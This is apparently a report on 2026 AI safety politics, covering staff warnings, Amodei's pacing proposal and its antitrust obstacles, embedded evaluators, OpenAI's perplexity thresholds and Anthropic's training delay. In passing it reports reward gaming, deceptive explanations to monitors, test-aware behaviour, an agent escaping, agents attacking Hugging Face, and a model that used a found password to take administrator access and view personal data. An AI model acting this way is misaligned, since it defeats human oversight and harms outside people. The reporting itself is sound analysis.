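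Coxon thought Anthropic understood the danger better than OpenAI did but kept building more capable models anyway. In his account, which The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* summarises, Anthropic believes that if it doesn't build advanced AI first, somebody less careful will. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and suggested an agreement between laboratories or a temporary ban on some capability improvements.

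In an interview quoted by Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would start to as the pressure increased. Outsiders can assess this prediction about incentives without access to Anthropic's secrets, but it gives regulators no specific misconduct to investigate.

Coxon left Anthropic with no shares, because he had been there for four months and they vest only after six. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Leaving was also easier for him than it would have been for a colleague with several years of shares still to vest. He may have kept some shares from OpenAI, where he had spent most of his short career.

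Current employees supported Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. In 2024, employees still at OpenAI had signed a much milder statement anonymously. Hubinger's reply suggests that fear of punishment isn't what keeps senior people at Anthropic from calling for a halt. Many of them agree about the danger but think they can do more good by staying.

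The same week, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, though some might not agree. Bloomberg's report of the meeting, carried in The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic responded that it was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases, according to *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Two days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his proposal for the companies to slow down together.

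Both companies had been moving in that direction for months, so Coxon may have had less influence than this sequence suggests. Anthropic had published its conditions for a joint pause in June. Altman had talked to White House officials in July about the need to pace AI, and OpenAI had stopped some training over the summer. Pachocki had recently written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) notes that Altman had rejected a public call for a pause in 2023, but that his tone had begun to change before Coxon resigned. It also isn't clear that the staff meeting took place after Coxon's post.

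Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing and audience of the AI safety debate more than it affected policy. The commentator Alberto thinks it brought safety concerns into the mainstream, so the public was receptive to Amodei's essay four days later. The day after the resignation, Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Coxon accepted that leaving wouldn't slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The only training pause later that month came after one of OpenAI's agents escaped.

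### The warnings of November 2026

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described alarm inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, some discussed keeping future models for internal use only, and others wanted training to stop.

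One of their two technical concerns was that RL can teach an advanced model to game its rewards and get around restrictions. The other was that models increasingly hid their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones sometimes gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the second concern is correct, it weakens one of the main ways a developer checks whether a model is safe.

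Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that some employees also feared executives would put profit first and had become "out of touch" with the risks. Its two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of the companies' staff, and people who want to raise an alarm are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes both replies, as well as the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

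Six days later, Amodei confirmed part of the reporting and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run. The article is unlikely to have caused the delay, because a company would need more than six days to decide on and plan one. But the same internal worries may have led to both the decision and the leaks. If so, staff influenced Anthropic mainly by arguing with their managers, and outsiders can barely measure the effect.

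### Employees who gain from speed

Most of the public evidence comes from people who want more caution, but their colleagues have strong financial reasons to want less. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July 2026 many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were about to become extremely rich, some of them billionaires. Anthropic went public in mid-November, which gave its employees' shares a daily market price.

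An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $300,000 if a pause lowered the company's value by 3%. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. If she valued her own life at that figure and thought only of herself, the pause would have to cut her risk of death by about 2.3 percentage points to be worth the loss. A much smaller reduction would be enough if she also cared about everyone else. Employees with shares could therefore still support a pause, but their shares make it easier for them to believe that the danger is small or that the pause wouldn't work.

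A pending sale of staff shares gave OpenAI's employees one reason to revolt in 2023. Ambition can have the same effect as money, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race seems to have helped drive researchers out of DeepMind. A manager considering a pause has to worry about the next Coxon, but also about employees who want money or success, and they may leave without writing an open letter.

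Wealth could eventually make some employees more independent, because they lose less by resigning once their shares have vested and they can sell them. Guggenheim reports that many were already looking for charitable causes to fund, and some of that money could go to organisations that press the companies to slow down.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at the frontier developers, so the balance between these groups is unknown. The closest substitute is an older survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for laboratories to stop together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. In that survey, 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is easy to agree with in principle, because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open and respondents didn't have to weigh what a pause would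 sacrifice. Researchers could learn more by asking employees which test result should stop their own company's next training run, and whether they would still want to stop if a rival continued and their shares lost value.

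## The proposal to slow down together, and the obstacle of competition law

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and should coordinate to do so. Any company can lawfully slow down alone, but a joint slowdown looks a lot like an agreement between rivals to hold back their products, which competition law exists largely to prevent.

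### The three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

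He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make their models behave as intended. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
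2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law required it.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, as far as anyone could verify them.

The second step could take several forms. The law firm Holland & Knight describes limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that reached a certain success rate at breaking into software would have to pass alignment tests before anyone developed it further.

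Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a joint stop of this kind in their 2023 paper, *Coordinated Pausing*. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. All of them would resume once their safeguards met agreed thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* considered four ways to run the scheme: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a law. It already described antitrust as a major obstacle. The scheme takes effect only when a model fails a test, while Amodei wanted everyone to slow down before then.

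### What the other companies endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg instead suggested that companies could deal with safety problems individually.

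These endorsements committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk backed the whole plan. Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators, which OpenAI could do without a competitor's agreement. Musk and Hassabis announced no specific measure, and none of the three proposed a rate of progress or a date. Like the answers Hassabis and Amodei gave at the World Economic Forum, the posts don't show whether a company would still hold back once its rivals had done so.

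David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slowdown was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. Competition law gives the companies a partial defence, because each can slow down alone but they would take a legal risk by agreeing to do so together.

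### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban most contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They use two methods to decide what is unreasonable.

Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal per se. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or limit output. A prosecutor has to prove that the companies made the agreement, but not that it did any harm, and the companies can't defend themselves by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at the agreement's purpose, the companies' market power and the likely effects, and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

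A slowdown can resemble a limit on output. Suppose three developers each plan to release a better model in January, then agree to wait until July. Their customers have to use older models for six more months, and none of the three risks losing customers to the others' new models during that time. Manufacturers who agreed not to improve their products would gain the same protection from competition.

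Governments have taken action against agreements to delay technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers would have a much more sympathetic case, because they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public, but a court might still treat them the same way.

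The Supreme Court has rejected public-interest defences from other groups. In 1978 it ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and build dangerous structures. The court replied that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. In 1990 the court found a boycott by court-appointed defence lawyers automatically illegal, even though the lawyers said that higher fees would improve the defence of poor people. Holland & Knight, which cites both cases, thinks a safety argument is unlikely to justify an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output.

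The engineers' case may also limit how much the rule of reason would help the developers, because courts applying the rule mainly count benefits to competition rather than benefits to the public, such as preventing a catastrophe. The developers could argue that a common standard gives customers a more reliable product, or that an AI disaster would destroy the market. No court seems to have ruled on either argument in a case about AI.

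The penalties are large enough to worry even these companies. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so if a court found that a delay had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, and executives have gone to prison for clear cases of price-fixing.

### Safety findings and release dates

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do.

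| What the companies do | How American law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Tell each other about a new attack, a dangerous flaw or a fix | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices, customers and business plans |
| Run joint tests or safety research, while each sets its own timetable | Courts would weigh the effects, and would probably allow it |
| Agree not to release a model until it passes a common test | Uncertain, because the test is a safety standard but also controls releases |
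| Agree on release dates or on a maximum amount of training | A serious risk of automatic illegality |

Suppose OpenAI discovers that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning. It can warn Google, and Google can decide by itself to postpone a model's release until March. If the two companies instead agree to wait until March, the delay is the same, but the agreement may be illegal because neither company has to worry that the other will release first.

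A joint pause has to remove that fear. In the stag hunt, an assurance from the rival can be enough to stop the race. Competition law lets companies share the evidence that would frighten them but makes it legally risky to give that assurance. Each company could make its own public promise and hope that others follow, though a promise worded as an offer to a competitor might also lead to a lawsuit.

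Even limited cooperation has drawn scrutiny. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He wouldn't discuss the case but said his division monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). *The “Safety” Cartel*, on the blog aicentral, cites an argument that Anthropic's programme for sharing its flaw-finding model Mythos Preview with selected partners could break the Sherman Act, because outsiders couldn't use the model.

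### What the existing protections cover

Congress passed the first version of what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, when it worried that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. The act protects qualifying joint ventures by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason and by letting members that notify the government within 90 days limit any damages to actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

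Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could probably use this law to pool research on how to monitor AI agents. But it doesn't cover most restrictions on the research that members do outside the venture, unless those restrictions protect the venture's secrets. So the three companies couldn't use a joint safety laboratory as legal cover for a promise to postpone their own training runs. Holland & Knight likewise concludes that the law offers only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

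Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would make a lawsuit by the department unlikely, but it wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing, and the department can change its mind.

The 2014 statement on cybersecurity, issued by the same two agencies, reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it. An analysis published on Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports. The statement doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate their capabilities, output or release timing.

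There is also no general guidance on cooperation between competitors, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, but by July they hadn't published new guidelines, according to aicentral.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection in special cases. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. For an AI slowdown, the government would have to want the agreement and find that a less restrictive one would not work.

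### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express. Later requests may have been wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

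There is a reasonable argument for some kind of protection. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that the risk of an investigation alone may deter clearly beneficial collaboration. A company's lawyers have little reason to approve a meeting with a competitor if they can't predict how a court will see it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) also thought antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had discussed in June.

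OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, took a different view. He said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. He compared the talks to cooperation between airlines. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News.

Current and former antitrust officials were mostly sceptical:

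- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that a request for regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He thought the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors, though he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.
- Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern.
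- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, argued that the government could already act against dangerous or defective products, and that AI had no exemption from existing laws.
- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

Kanter is right about a safe product that a company can build alone. But a company that wants to slow down may not be able to unless its rivals do too, and what he calls "legitimate collaboration" probably doesn't include a promise to slow down together. Khan's approach might reduce the need for such a promise. If courts made reckless companies pay for the damage they caused, racing would be less profitable for all of them. However, no company could pay for the worst disasters, and courts can award damages only after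 the harm is done.

Smaller developers had a commercial reason to object. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the proposal as the latest effort by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. He wrote that if the technology was as important as they claimed, a few companies with similar interests shouldn't write those rules "behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

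Gomez has a point, because a slowdown could protect the leaders without raising prices. If everyone agrees to stop at the leaders' current level, a follower can catch up but never overtake them. If the limits come with expensive tests, the follower may not catch up either. The leaders' motives could still be honest, and a limit on the most advanced models would also stop them from extending their lead. Whether the plan protects the leaders depends on who sets the limits and how much it costs to comply.

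The experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected a formal exemption but wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that regulators should weigh safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

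Much of this disagreement arises because people use "safety coordination" to mean both sharing safety findings and jointly pacing development. Lehane, Woodward and Kanter are probably right that companies can share safety findings without an exemption. Amodei is right that stronger forms of pacing need government help. A narrow waiver for conversations would let companies discuss a slowdown, but it is unclear whether it would let them agree to one.

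In mid-September the Trump administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Woodward said no company had yet contacted his office, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have published an update by early December. An article in Lawfare had suggested a modest version, in which the agencies would promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help joint research, but a promise between developers to delay a model would still be legally risky.

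### How outsiders could check a slowdown

A company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Embedded evaluators could provide this information. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

How well this works would depend on the kind of limit. Evaluators could check a cap on computing power by comparing the company's records of training jobs with its chip activity and its data centres' electricity use. But companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a company could obey the cap and still advance quickly. A rule against using a new model for research would be harder to check, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability work. To check a limit on capability itself, evaluators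 would have to test the models, which may recognise the tests and behave differently.

If one organisation placed evaluators in every company, it could tell each whether the others were complying without passing on their secrets. Competitors would then share less sensitive information, though this wouldn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. The evaluators would also help developers find out sooner if a rival had sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can collapse if that discovery takes too long.

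Amodei's plan would give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. By 30 November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. thezvi considers the promise excellent but writes that it hasn't been fully carried out in practice. He says the laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

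Evaluators can still do useful work with less access, as METR and Redwood Research did in their pilot review of OpenAI. But incomplete access matters more when evaluators try to prove that something isn't happening. To confirm that a company has not started a secret training run, for example, they need to know about every cluster it could use, including rented ones.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators could be independent even with full access. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the idea, have power because governments require banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can withdraw the invitation. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers around them, they may hope for a job at the company. If the company's backers match the engineers'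 salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are meant to check. He thinks they could end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed.

These are serious objections to using evaluators as a substitute for regulation, but weaker ones to having evaluators at all, since a company that expelled them after a bad report would have to explain why. Paying evaluators from a public fund and barring them from moving straight to a job at the company would help with the conflict of interest over pay. Amodei has since asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to accept evaluators, which partly answers Karpf's charge that he trusts the industry to regulate itself.

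### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His opposition was a bigger obstacle than any disagreement between the companies, because Amodei's second and third steps both depend on the American government.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators. Meta and xAI made the same promises as the other companies, even though Zuckerberg hadn't supported a slowdown. But the accord doesn't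 commit any of the six companies to develop AI more slowly.

The accord probably doesn't protect a joint slowdown from antitrust law either. In the 1940 case that established the modern ban on price-fixing, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court answered that informal approval didn't protect them, because Congress had specified how companies could get immunity. A meeting at the White House may discourage prosecutors from bringing a case, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or a later administration.

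### The China objection

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that Chinese developers would use it to catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, writing that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a significant national security risk.

This limits what his second step can achieve without the third. Epoch AI estimates that China lags by seven months on average. If American companies progressed at half their normal speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would last 14 months, and the most dangerous American models would arrive seven months later. Amodei hopes for a year or two of delay. Even his own higher estimates of the lead, which go up to 12 months, would allow only the bottom of that range.

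The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. But Chinese developers learn from American research and products, so they might slow down too if American developers did. Catching up with the leader may be easier than pushing the technology forward alone. For this reason, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. Better security could lengthen the lead by making American models harder to steal or copy.

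Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. But in China, the controls make the proposal look like an attempt to stay ahead. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing the proposal's supporters of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from the governance of AI. Cooperation might still be possible despite the controls, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited some weapons while competing in almost everything else. But China has little reason to slow down for a rival that is trying to weaken its industry, unless it also fears losing control of its own systems.

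Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares it to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

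After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. These could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither country agreed to slow its research.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed limits within hours of each other. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concentrates on legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

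1. Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
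3. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and could stop the training or use of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no specific thresholds.

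A law requiring AI companies to slow down would avoid much of the antitrust problem. The companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other, and they can generally lobby for such a law together without breaking the Sherman Act. The law would also bind a company that would have refused a voluntary deal.

The fourth principle would matter most for recursive self-improvement, because its effect depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the existing model makes research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one 2.5 times as fast. During a 75-day wait, the developer would do the equivalent of 142.5 days of unaided research instead of 187.5. It could make up the difference in 18 days with the new model, so that is how far the rule would set it back. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would set the developer back by about 61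 days. The rule would therefore slow ordinary progress only a little, but it would slow an explosion much more. A company might try to escape it by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as "much more capable".

thezvi supports the principles but worries about how easily companies could satisfy them on paper. A developer can write a long risk assessment that hides the important facts, and a required test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. Regulators with the power to stop a training run would solve part of this, provided they had enough skilled staff to know when to use it.

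Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the rules. These conditions make the plan harder to dismiss as a request for protection. Gomez could still object that a small company would face the heaviest rules just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders.

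### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, contains two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people. The second is that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

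The first principle goes further than Amodei's in one respect. He would let a company continue if its safety kept up with its model's capability, while OpenAI argues that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. OpenAI would focus first on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

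OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to check compliance. Constantin notes that it also doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that it leaves the role of governments open. Altman admitted that this was a high-level idea and that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

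Without a law, the details of an agreement would also have to pass antitrust review. Competitors who agree not to build a model above a certain level limit their products much more directly than competitors who exchange safety findings, so Lehane's point that safety talks need no waiver doesn't extend to such an agreement.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI favours using perplexity, together with other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it didn't see during training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the case for this approach on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

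If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over the text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 45% at a score of 0.8.

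Small improvements in perplexity can bring large new abilities. Pachocki reports that after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI's systems began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The best argument for using perplexity as a warning sign is that a limit could apply before anyone had thought of a test for a new ability. But because these abilities are hard to predict, nobody can say in advance which score is dangerous.

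Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Companies bound by such a limit today could put more effort into reinforcement learning and keep advancing.

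Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either, a problem that Microsoft's AI chief raised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 each. If one divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they score 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is about as large as the whole improvement since GPT-3.5, but it reflects only how the models split up words.

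Companies could correct this by measuring the loss per character instead of per token and using the same test text. They would have to keep the text secret, because a model could memorise it during training. OpenAI calculates its current scores with its own code, so outsiders can't check them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify that a company had met the safety milestone. An embedded evaluator could check the scores and verify the milestone by running every company's models on a secret test text, but only if the companies gave it access to their unreleased models.

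## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 and the pressure of investors

In his 30 November essay calling for a law, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and was voluntarily adopting a short version of the waiting period he wanted for the whole industry. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq 11 days earlier, so investors could react to the news within minutes.

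### What stopped and what continued

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

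Amodei named the months but not the days, so the length of the delay is uncertain. A run due on 1 November that started on 31 January would be 13 weeks late, more than twice the minimum delay.

Anthropic took three other steps that could slow it down:

- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt.
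- It paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The hold on releases covers some newer models and lasts until Anthropic has better classifiers for blocking misuse, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software engineer.
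- It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users). Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

Much of Anthropic's work continued. The company announced no general stop to RL or smaller experiments, and it kept selling its existing models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month the new run was due to start. It was also improving its pretraining data and RL environments, which should help the next model when training begins. Some research was due to move to new, highly restricted computing clusters, which suggests that Anthropic meant to continue it under tighter security.

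The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and it will probably delay Anthropic only slightly for now. If a new model raised the speed-up of research from 1.9 times to 2.5 times, the wait would set Anthropic back by about three and a half days, or about 11 days if the speed-up rose to ten times. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

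### The delay in the prospectus

The essay followed an earlier disclosure. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus warning investors of the risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

One of those risks was that safety work could slow the company down. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The filing described a late start, so the company probably didn't interrupt a run that was under way, although the headline says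 it halted training.

Tech Trenches treats this, probably correctly, as the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The filing says Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay, which fits a decision made in October about a run due in November. If the run had already been more than a month late on 26 October, its original date would have been in September, which contradicts Amodei's account. The prospectus mentions theft as a reason for the delay, while Amodei also mentions alignment. The company may have added alignment later, or its lawyers may have chosen the reason most relevant to investors, since a thief who copied the weights would take Anthropic's most valuable asset.

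The prospectus also complicates Amodei's statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. It describes four models that reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password while working on an impossible task. It used the password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

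Reuters called these failures previously undisclosed, but they may overlap with the breaches Anthropic reported in the summer, since the company also responded to those by suspending some evaluations and pausing its riskier RL environments.

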